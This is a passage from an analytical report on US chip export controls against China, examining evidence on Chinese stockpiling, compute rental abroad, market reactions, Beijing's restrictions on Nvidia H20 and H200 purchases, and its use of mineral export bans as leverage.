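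A change in imports is also harder to interpret than a change in exports. Pessimistic exporters stop investing in a market, so their sales fall. A pessimistic chip buyer may buy more now to build a stockpile, or less because it is moving its software to Huawei's chips. To tell which, an economist would need to know each company's chip inventory and spending on substitutes. The model also assumes that policy moves between a few known regimes, but Washington has introduced new chip rules almost every year.

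Chipmaking equipment would be a more promising place to start. China imports many kinds of tool from several countries, and Washington, The Hague and Tokyo have restricted them at different times. A researcher could compare Chinese purchases of tools that were likely to come under control next with purchases of tools that were not. If purchases of the exposed tools rose relative to the others months before a rule, buyers probably expected it. Alessandria and colleagues cite similar evidence that American importers stocked up in the 1990s before each annual decision on China's trade status. This approach would measure what tool buyers expect over the coming months, but it would reveal little about what China's leaders expect five years ahead.

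### What the samples leave out

The sanctions studies mostly concern a government that wants another to change a policy. Morgan and colleagues have a category for denying strategic materials, but they include a case only if the sender demands some change in behaviour. The October 2022 chip rule made almost no such demands, so most of it would be hard to include in their list, though its threat to blacklist companies if Beijing blocked inspections would fit easily.

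Great powers are also rarely the targets. China was the target in about 45 of the 1,412 cases (3.2 percent), and the list ends in 2005, when its economy was much smaller. Half of the cases with a known end were over within a year and three quarters within 2.7 years, while the chip controls are in their fifth year. The average success rate in this sample is therefore a poor guide to a long contest over a technology that both governments consider decisive.

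Dependence causes the hardest problem because governments partly choose how dependent they are. A state friendly to Washington trades more with it and has fewer reasons to defy it, so friendship may cause both its dependence and its good behaviour. South Korea and Taiwan are useful cases because they depended on the United States and still wanted nuclear weapons. A government that plans to defy a supplier may also reduce its dependence first, as Japan tried to do from 1937, so a statistician who finds that independent states are more defiant may have cause and effect reversed. Studies of Chinese companies can sometimes avoid this problem because a new rule may hit one firm and spare a similar one for reasons outside their control.

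## How Chinese companies and investors have responded

A Chinese company that buys extra chips while it can still get all it needs probably expects less access later. The dates of American export rules therefore offer a way to test whether companies act on expected supply as well as current supply. The test is imperfect because companies everywhere were buying more AI hardware in the same years and Beijing was subsidising new chip factories.

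### Stockpiling before new rules

The United States restricted China's purchases of high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024. Four months earlier, Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, that Huawei, the search company Baidu and some startups were stockpiling this memory from Samsung because they expected a ban. The companies had been buying more since early 2024, and China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from the product in the first half of that year. Growing demand for AI could have produced the same sales, so the evidence for stockpiling depends on what three unnamed sources said about the buyers' motives. If the sources were right, the companies correctly anticipated the rule and acted most of a year before it.

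Chipmaking tools show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions* cites Chinese customs data showing that tool imports reached $4.3 billion in October 2023, 80 percent more than a year before. The United States announced tighter tool controls on 17 October and applied them from November. These machines take months to build and deliver, so buyers must have ordered most of them before the announcement. The 80 percent figure may exaggerate the rush, because the first American tool controls began in October 2022 and could have reduced imports that month.

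Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tried to remove such distortions in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre. They studied four rounds of American controls from 2020 to 2023, using monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024 in 32 categories of chips, wafers and tools. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled semiconductor goods to China. These comparisons account for both a worldwide boom in tools and a general rise in Chinese demand for semiconductor goods.

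The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 percent. The change in American tool exports was not statistically significant, while other economies' tool exports to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan. Taiwan was the only one of these economies whose exports of chips and tools to China fell.

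China bought more chipmaking tools in total, so its factories were doing more than replacing American machines they could no longer get. Its tool imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. Other countries' tool exports rose noticeably about eight months after a control took effect, which for the October 2022 rule means mid-2023. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own tool controls that year, so buyers had a reason to hurry. Bonnet and colleagues interpret the surge as a response to the possibility of tighter restrictions.

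Their method cannot rule out a Chinese subsidy for the same tools that Washington controlled, which is a real possibility because both governments were interested in the machines that matter most for advanced chips. The figures for finished chips look more like stockpiling. Other economies' chip exports to China rose at first, then fell below their expected level after about eight months, as they would if buyers had stocked up and then stopped ordering. Over the whole period, however, the average effect on these exports was not statistically significant.

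Raw import totals are a poor guide to hoarding. According to Lenta.ru's *Партнер России нарастил импорт чипов на 52 процента* (2026), China spent 52 percent more on imported chips in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier, but the number of chips rose by only 8.5 percent, so the average price rose by about 40 percent. World chip sales in April were almost double those of April 2025, so most of the extra spending probably reflects the global boom rather than Chinese buyers stocking up before the next rule.

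### Renting abroad what companies could not buy

Renting computing time abroad became a large business. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that one supplier, Megaspeed International, installed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia and sold computing time on them to large Chinese technology companies.

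*Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article for German investors, reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that about 23 percent of China's AI computing power came from abroad and that Southeast Asia supplied about three quarters of the remote access. The institute expected China to have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips by the end of 2026 and to add the equivalent of 1.3 million more in 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports the institute's forecast that, before the new rule, rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's total by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent.

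These estimates give a rough idea of how much computing capacity the November 2026 rule could deny China. Without the rule, rented capacity would have grown from about 0.4 million H100 equivalents (23 percent of 1.7 million) to about 1 million (a third of 3 million). That growth of 0.6 million is nearly half of everything China expected to add in 2027. If the rule stopped the growth but left existing rentals alone, China would finish 2027 with about 2.4 million instead of 3 million. If the rule also ended existing rentals, China would finish with about 2 million. Both losses are upper limits, because Chinese firms can still rent from data centres in the United States, use foreign data centres for recommendation systems, and stay below the rule's threshold.

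Most of the renting was a response to an existing ban on purchases, so it is weaker evidence of expectations than the memory purchases are. The contracts are better evidence because many ran for several years. A company that thought the US government would soon block rentals would have been unlikely to sign one, unless it could leave without paying. These customers seem to have expected rentals to remain available, as the Commerce Department's earlier advice had given them reason to. Renting was also a fairly cheap way to wait for Chinese chips to improve, since the customer owned no ageing stock.

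Smuggling was another way to get chips. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests smuggling but does not prove it, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

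Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said two days after the November rule that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of his company's next models. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* also reports that Alibaba warned of effects on its data centres abroad. Alibaba had been hedging by expanding overseas while designing its own AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, which it had presented in September as the most powerful in China.

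### What share prices showed on 17 November 2026

The Commerce Department published the remote-access rule on Monday 16 November, and Asian markets reacted the next day. Shares in the AI developer MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5 percent, and shares in Z.AI, another developer, fell 6.8 percent. Shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent. Investors evidently expected the developers to lose computing power and Chinese chipmakers to gain customers.

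Researchers use an event study to measure how much a piece of news changes investors' expectations. They estimate how a share would have moved with the rest of the market and attribute the remainder to the news. The November figures are raw price changes, and two of the three are the day's extremes, so they may overstate the lasting effect. Investors also had other reasons to be uneasy. Headlines that morning on the Chinese financial site 中金在线's *中信里昂：远程访问新规或催化中国AI实验室加速转向国产芯片* (2026) mentioned a sharp fall in American shares and bad news for technology companies. A bad day for technology could explain some of the developers' losses, but not SMIC's rise.

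Investors had also had some warning. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and the best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned the week before, and Beijing was already preparing for tougher rules. If, for example, the rule would cut MiniMax's value by 16 percent and investors had thought it 60 percent likely, the shares would already have fallen by 9.6 percentage points, leaving 6.4 for the day of the announcement. A moderate fall that day can therefore understate a large effect if investors partly expected the news.

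One day's share prices are less useful for comparing firms. According to a summary by 中金在线, the broker CLSA expected the rule to speed up Chinese laboratories' move to domestic chips, but also to slow model releases and lower profits in the short term. CLSA thought Z.AI was relatively well placed, yet its shares fell slightly further than MiniMax's. The rise in SMIC's shares could reflect higher chip prices or an expectation of more state support, so it does not show that SMIC can make more chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reported that shares across the AI chip supply chain were still surging on 1 December, but by then Congress was preparing further restrictions, which gave investors new reasons to buy.

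Earlier restrictions moved share prices in the same way. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* measured returns after Washington put Chinese firms on the Entity List. The listed firms' American suppliers lost 2.9 percent relative to the market, while their Chinese suppliers gained 3.5 percent. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined 250 such events between 2010 and 2022. American suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent, an average loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in all.

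One study found no unusual share price movement in the ten days before a listing was announced, so investors did not see individual listings coming. Chinese memory buyers, by contrast, seem to have anticipated the December 2024 rule by months. The direction of American policy was probably easier to predict than which company would be listed next. If so, many firms had reason to prepare, including those that Washington never listed.

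Share prices measure expected profits, but lost sales are harder to observe. ITIF (2025), an American think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, modelled a complete end to American chip sales to China. It estimated that American chip companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year and that their research spending would fall by 24 percent. Sales to China have not ended completely, so these estimates do not measure what the controls have cost so far.

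### What happened to firms that lost supply

Crosignani and colleagues also compared American companies whose Chinese customers Washington had listed with similarly sized companies in the same industry, over the three years before and after each listing. The affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. An American company may fear that an unlisted customer will resell its goods to a listed one, or that the customer will be listed next. A Chinese firm could therefore lose its supplier even if no rule applied to it, and its managers had good reason to lower their expectations of future access when a competitor was listed. Listed firms responded by finding new Chinese suppliers and buying more from foreign companies outside American control.

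The researchers counted 732 Chinese entities on the American lists but could match only 92 of them to suppliers, because many business relationships never appear in public records. Of 156 cases, they also left out the 17 in which the first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This tilts the sample towards strong effects, though they report similar, if less precise, results when those cases are included.

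Two other studies examine Chinese firms directly, and their findings differ. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's July 2006 draft covered 77 product categories, and the final rule dropped 18 of them. Using records up to 2013, they compared Chinese firms that had imported goods in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped ones.

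*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare each firm that Washington put on the Entity List with similar firms that were not yet listed.

| Study | Outcome for affected firms | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Controlled imports from the United States | −89.5% |
| | Controlled imports from all countries | −55.4% |
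| | Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| | Patent applications | +41.3% |
| | Sales | −3.4% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Revenue | −58% |
| | Total assets | −36% |
| | Employees | −33% |
| | Solvency ratio (ability to cover debts) | No clear change |

The difference probably largely reflects how much each group of firms lost. The 2007 rule took away some inputs from companies that could otherwise trade normally, and they spent more on research while their sales barely fell. Being placed on the Entity List can cut a firm off from nearly all American goods, and listed firms shrank. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that listing also reduced the number and quality of a firm's patents, though less for firms that already had many. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found the opposite, with listed firms producing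 more innovation. In any case, a patent records an invention, which may not become a working product.

The 2007 results are also weaker when Liu and colleagues match each affected firm with a similar one. Patents still rise, but the increase in research spending is no longer statistically significant. They found a 361 percent rise in relevant patents among domestic suppliers of the controlled goods, but from a base of only about 0.02 patents per firm a year. The tax records they used to identify suppliers begin in 2014, so they had to infer earlier supply links from later data. Imports of the controlled goods rose gradually before the rule, which they suggest may reflect anticipation. Firms had been able to read the draft since July 2006.

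Anticipation is a bigger problem for the Entity List study, because its method assumes that firms did not change their behaviour before Washington listed them. A company that foresaw its listing and stockpiled would look richer just before the listing and better supplied just after it. Revenue fell by 35 percent in the first year and 82 percent by the fifth, which would fit firms gradually using up their stockpiles, although the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list had enough data to study, and companies that collapsed quickly are missing. Some firms may also have moved business to unlisted affiliates, which would make the damage look larger than it was. The solvency result is consistent with firms surviving as smaller businesses.

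### How far Chinese chips have got

Chinese factories are now using machines bought abroad to make substitutes for the foreign chips they cannot get. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from an American think tank that wants tighter tool controls, estimates that China has several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type that it could import more freely. According to the report, these machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026 for Huawei's AI processors. A die is one piece of silicon, and a processor may need several, along with high-bandwidth memory. The number of finished processors will therefore be much lower if many dies are faulty or memory is scarce.

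Unlike a stockpiled chip, a lithography machine keeps producing chips, and its owner can learn to get more out of it. If Chinese companies did rush to buy tools in 2023 because they expected to lose access, those purchases may have done more for their independence than stockpiling chips did.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

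Chinese developers are using Huawei's AI chips for real work. The AI company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* cites reports that DeepSeek will also train its next large model on Huawei chips. That would be a bigger step, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing, while a company can spread users' requests over many small groups of chips.

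The same article reports that Huawei expects to finish its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. A new processor takes years to design, so the November rule cannot have caused most of that progress. The rule may have given Huawei a reason to announce the date, or to accept a less polished product sooner.

Other Chinese designers are moving towards domestic suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) quotes industry insiders who expect short-term disruption and wonder whether Chinese factories have enough capacity. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. More of them will compete for the same production lines at home, and part of Huawei's gain may come from its smaller rivals' losses.

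### What subsidies and demand would have caused anyway

China wanted to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a Chinese plan of September 2015 aimed for domestic firms to supply half of the tools for 90 to 32 nanometre chips before 2020, and for Chinese products to largely replace imports in key industries by 2025. ISI Markets' *As US chip restrictions widen, China balances export success, import dependency* shows that Chinese chip output nearly quadrupled over ten years, but imports rose at a similar pace.

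Demand for AI was another cause. Alibaba's revenue from AI and cloud computing rose 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and its capital spending rose 60 percent to 50.5 billion yuan. Both increases came before the November rule. A company growing this fast would be buying chips, designing its own and building data centres even if it fully trusted American supply.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes the switch to domestic chips to a combination of public investment, government purchasing rules and companies' sense that foreign supply had become risky. The evidence is not sufficient to assign a percentage to each cause, but some of the behaviour is hard to explain without the controls. Subsidies alone do not explain why companies stockpiled Samsung memory shortly before a ban, and a general boom does not explain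 why purchases of controlled tools rose so much faster than purchases of uncontrolled ones. The overall growth in Chinese chip production can be explained without the controls, because it was already well under way.

The controls probably affected the timing of companies' decisions more than their long-term goals. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg after the November rule that Beijing's priority was to end its reliance on the United States within two to three years, and that the timeline "has accelerated but hasn't changed". Private companies may be less committed to that goal. Tencent and its competitors used foreign computing power until Washington restricted it, which suggests that many would still choose Nvidia's chips if they could get them. When such a company buys Huawei's chips, it may do so because it expects American supply to end or because its own government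 is pressing it to.

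## What the Chinese government has said and done

Chinese leaders were calling for domestic substitutes for foreign technology many years before the United States restricted AI chips. They may have expected to lose foreign supply, or wanted a strong chip industry regardless of US policy. Their plans and speeches show when the policy was set but little about the motive. Beijing's limits on purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of the motive, because Beijing imposed them while Washington was loosening its own rules.

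### Self-reliance before and after the shocks

In February 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a science plan that aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology to below 30 percent by 2020. The plan stated that in fields vital to the economy and national security, real core technology "cannot be bought". Chinese companies could then buy almost any commercial chip they wanted. Larger programmes followed, both before and after Washington cut off individual Chinese companies in 2018 and 2019.

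| Date | Step by Beijing | Foreign supply at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2014 | Chip industry guidelines, then a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan | Nearly all commercial chips on sale |
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with a target of 70 percent domestic supply of core components and materials by 2025 | Washington had recently blocked Intel processors for some Chinese supercomputers |
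| October 2019 | Second round of the chip fund, about 204 billion yuan | Huawei on the Entity List since May |
| October 2020 | Party leaders make technological self-reliance a "strategic support" for development in the next five-year plan | TSMC had stopped making Huawei's chips in September |
| May 2024 | Third round of the chip fund, 344 billion yuan | Best AI chips under American control since October 2022 |
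| October 2025 | Party proposals for the 2026 to 2030 plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other fields | Washington had reopened sales of the H20 |

In April 2016, before the first of these companies lost its supply, Xi Jinping told a meeting on internet policy that having core technology controlled by others was "our greatest hidden danger". He compared a company that depended on others for core technology to a house built on someone else's foundations, but added that innovation at home did not mean research behind closed doors.

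Two years later the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. While the ban was in force, Xi told China's leading scientists that key technologies could not be "asked for, bought or begged for". President Trump restored ZTE's supply that July in return for a $1 billion fine. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, cutting it off from most American suppliers, and in 2020 extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for it.

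Official language about core technology barely changed between 2006 and 2018. Xi introduced a new idea in an April 2020 speech, which the Party journal *Qiushi* published that autumn. He said China should make international supply chains more dependent on it, to build a "powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against foreigners who might cut off its supply. That dependence gives Washington a reason not to attempt a cut-off, while self-reliance reduces China's losses if one happens.

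### Was the policy settled before the controls?

Bresnick (2026) argues that China is already committed to replacing American chips. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he says Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness over a decade ago and have spent heavily on the industry ever since. They know that Washington could cut them off at any time, even if it temporarily pauses the restrictions. Beijing therefore buys the best American chips it can get while funding replacements. On this view, American sales help China's AI companies now without slowing the effort to replace those chips, so Washington gives up little by keeping its controls strict.

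The dates support much of this. In March 2018, weeks before the ZTE ban and more than a year before Huawei's listing, the press reported that officials were raising up to 200 billion yuan for the second round of the chip fund. The fund raised almost exactly that amount in 2019. China also had a commercial motive, since by 2013 it was spending more than $200 billion a year on imported chips, about as much as on crude oil.

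Other specialists on China hold that the plans had little force until the shocks of 2019 and 2022 redirected planners and united private firms behind the state. Before 2018, a Chinese phone maker that chose an American chip got a better product from a supplier that seemed reliable. The state could fund chip factories but could not make private companies buy from them, and a chip factory improves largely by filling orders. The bans on ZTE and Huawei gave every Chinese electronics company its own reason to want a second supplier. If this view is right, American policy brought Chinese chipmakers the customers that subsidies had failed to attract. The government also changed after the October 2022 controls. In March 2023 Xi publicly accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression", and the Party created a commission to direct science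 and technology policy.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can set its goal early and still work much harder towards it after a shock. They do disagree about private firms. Bresnick reports that Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools domestically. Officials would have little need for such orders if companies shared their pessimism about American supply. The shocks of 2019 and 2022 probably strengthened support for the state's effort more at Huawei and its suppliers than at Alibaba or Tencent, which could still buy or rent Nvidia's chips.

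China's early start does not prove that expectations were unimportant. Moscow withdrew its engineers from China in 1960, and Washington suspended technology licences after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. The planners of 2006 and 2014 may have been acting on a decades-old expectation that foreign supply was unreliable. If so, a single president's promise would have to outweigh that long record. Bresnick would then be right that such promises achieve little, but the reason would be China's long-held expectations about access.

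### Guidance against the H20

Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases of American AI chips well before Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025. In September 2024, Bloomberg's *China Urges Local Companies to Stay Away From Nvidia's AI Chips* (Li, Hawkins and Wu, 2024) reported that officials were steering companies away from the H20, which was then legal to sell. The officials wanted to help Chinese chipmakers and to prepare companies for further American restrictions, which did follow. The second aim is unusually direct evidence that expected access shaped policy, since nothing had yet interrupted the H20's supply.

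According to Quartz, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had advised Alibaba, Tencent and others by March 2025 against buying Nvidia's weaker chips. Companies paid little attention at first. The agency also had energy efficiency rules that could have kept the chips out, but officials were not strictly enforcing them. Orders for the H20, one of the weaker chips, reportedly rose after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January.

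Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC on 15 July, saying that the United States wanted to stay one step ahead of what the Chinese could build so that they kept buying American chips (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). He said it would sell them its "fourth best" product, and enough of it that their developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack".

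According to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, Chinese officials found the remark insulting, and three agencies stepped up their efforts to keep companies from buying the H20. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, told large firms such as ByteDance to stop new orders until it had finished a security review. The planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* adds that talk of addiction recalled the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to open its market to the drug.

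Bloomberg published a less dramatic account on 12 August, citing more than half a dozen people familiar with the policy (republished in Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Over several weeks, officials had sent companies letters that discouraged use of the H20 without banning it, and they objected most strongly to its use in government and national security work. In some letters, they asked firms why they needed it when Chinese chips were available. According to Bloomberg, officials were concerned that Nvidia's chips might contain location tracking or a remote off switch, which Nvidia denies, and that Chinese chipmakers needed customers. Bloomberg quoted Lutnick on rare earths but did not mention his remark about addiction.

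The campaign was already ten months old by the time of the remark, so the remark cannot have started it, but it probably made officials enforce it harder. Its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the security worries, because American lawmakers were then proposing to require location checks on advanced chips. The Financial Times account also relies on unnamed people, and a Chinese official may prefer to explain a policy as a response to an insult rather than as protection for Huawei.

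The economists' model of coercion implies that a dominant supplier should reassure its customers that it will limit its demands. Lutnick instead described Chinese buyers' dependence as the goal. He was probably trying to reassure Americans who thought the sale too generous, but his words also gave Chinese buyers grounds to expect that Washington would one day use that dependence against them.

In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel tests and orders of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them. According to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*, Beijing had in effect blocked the H20 from about August, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said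 the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

The H200 was a harder case for Beijing than the H20, because it performs about six times as well. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, at around $27,000 each. In January 2026, in the week that Washington formally approved the sales, Chinese customs told its agents that the chip could not enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One person briefed on the instructions told Reuters they were "basically a ban for now".

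By late January Beijing had begun to approve purchases in batches, according to LexisNexis. Few chips seem to have arrived, since Bresnick wrote in June that Beijing had approved no H200 imports. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could buy up to 100,000 under its American licence, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

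In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 a chip, that is about 90,000 H200s, so most of the Hong Kong stock was evidently not part of that quarter's sales. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these products to China, without explaining why.

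Beijing published no ban, but there is strong evidence that it held back purchases. Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times each found people who described its instructions, and prices are further evidence. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, while hundreds of thousands of the same chips remained across the border.

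### Why refuse chips that are on sale?

Beijing left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, so it must have thought that buying them had some drawback besides the price. If its only concern had been that American supply would end, it would have had a good reason to let the chips in. Chinese companies could have stockpiled them, as they did with Samsung's memory chips in 2024, while building substitutes.

Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei's sales, though the figures for 2026 suggest that Huawei hardly needed the help. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, told Bloomberg in 2025 that Beijing seemed to be creating a captive market large enough to absorb Huawei's output while still letting companies buy H20s for needs that Huawei could not meet. Bresnick gives Huawei's expected output for 2026 as 750,000 of its newest AI chips. If Beijing had also admitted all 600,000 of the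 waiting H200s, the two together would have come to 1.35 million chips, and companies had ordered more than two million. Buyers sometimes order more than they need when a product is scarce, and the chips differ in power, but Huawei could probably have sold everything it made.

Software explains the refusal better. The more code Chinese engineers write for Nvidia's chips, the more a later cut-off would hurt, so stockpiling would add to China's dependence. Beijing's rules fit this concern. Officials wanted companies to reserve the H200 for training, where Chinese chips fall short, and to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models), which they handle adequately. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who called the July decision a "middle-ground solution" that relieved a shortage of chips for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

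The requirement to keep most of the chips outside the mainland is harder to reconcile with fear of a cut-off. Washington can interfere more easily with a data centre in Southeast Asia than with one in Inner Mongolia, and it did so three months later with the remote-access rule. A planner worried only about losing supply would want the chips at home. The requirement makes more sense if Beijing wanted its companies to train good models but also wanted to reserve the domestic market for Chinese hardware.

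Some of China's restraint may also have been a bargaining tactic. Reuters' sources in January 2026 did not know whether Beijing wanted to protect its industry, was still undecided, or was using the chips as leverage in talks with Washington. China may have refused the H200 in the hope of being offered the newer Blackwell. If so, the only result by December was Trump's remark about selling Blackwell chips in two or three years.

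Beijing kept pressing companies to buy Chinese chips through two American reversals on export restrictions, and it relaxed only as far as a shortage of training capacity required. This supports the view that promises of supply change little, but neither reversal was a serious promise. Sales of both the H20 and the H200 required a payment to the US government, and the H200 also came with a cap on quantity and tests in the United States. The same administration had banned the H20 three months before allowing it again. These episodes show how Beijing treats an offer that it has good reason to think temporary, and nobody has tried making it one that would be hard for Washington to withdraw.

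### Satellite navigation as a precedent

China faced a similar choice before, with the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military runs. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before an inspection found none, and Chinese accounts say that the Americans cut off its GPS signal. Chinese officers later also blamed a lost signal for missiles that went astray when China fired them near Taiwan in 1996. The usual conclusion is that these humiliations led China to build its own system, BeiDou.

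The dates fit only part of that story. The engineer Chen Fangyun proposed the two-satellite system that became BeiDou in 1983, and the government approved it in 1994. The missile tests came later, so they cannot have prompted the project, though the *Yinhe* affair a few months before the approval could have helped to win it. BeiDou already had advocates a decade before these incidents, much as the chip fund came before the ban on ZTE.

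China kept developing BeiDou, its own satellite navigation system, even as its access to foreign systems improved. In May 2000 the United States stopped deliberately degrading the GPS signal available to civilians, and China launched its first two navigation satellites later that year. China joined Galileo, the European Union's rival project, in 2003, and still approved a larger version of BeiDou in 2004. BeiDou reached global coverage in 2020. Chinese planners evidently did not see a more generous American policy as a reason to rely on GPS.

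However, a power can want its own satellite navigation system without fearing a cut-off. The Europeans also built one, although most of them were American allies. A power with the money to run its own navigation satellites tends to want them, particularly for its armed forces. The incidents of the 1990s may have affected BeiDou's timing and budget more than the decision to build it.

China could also use GPS freely while it built BeiDou as a replacement, because a phone can receive American and Chinese signals at once. AI developers find it much harder to write for two kinds of chip, and a chip that nobody writes software for does not improve. Beijing therefore has a good reason to turn away some American chips, though it never needed to turn away GPS.

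### Minerals as a counter-threat

Beijing has put Xi's idea of a deterrent into practice mainly through minerals. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration's last round of chip controls on China, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, satellites and weapons. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but mines only 36 percent of the world's antimony. A supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches full control, so the threat over gallium is much stronger than the threat over antimony.

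Fortune (2025) reports that Beijing stopped exporting rare earths entirely in 2025 in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, and that this pressure probably helped persuade him to let Nvidia and AMD chips back into China. Lutnick publicly linked the two, saying that China would get H20s as it delivered magnets, which contain rare earths. Beijing denied that the H20 was part of any bargain, and its letters against the chip suggest that it may not have asked for it. The first licences came just over a week after the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the magnet problem "solved", but also after Huang had met Trump and agreed to share revenue, so either event could explain them.

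The clearest success came that autumn. When Washington extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, Beijing responded with much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, each government suspended its new measures. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. Bresnick, who opposes the American concessions, writes that Washington pursued a truce over technology because China's rare earth controls had "spooked" it.

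Unlike the American chip controls of 2022, these measures have the structure of a deterrent threat. China kept selling, named the kind of act that would make it stop, and suspended the penalty when Washington drew back, so the United States could see what it would gain from restraint.

### From the November warning to the December robot controls

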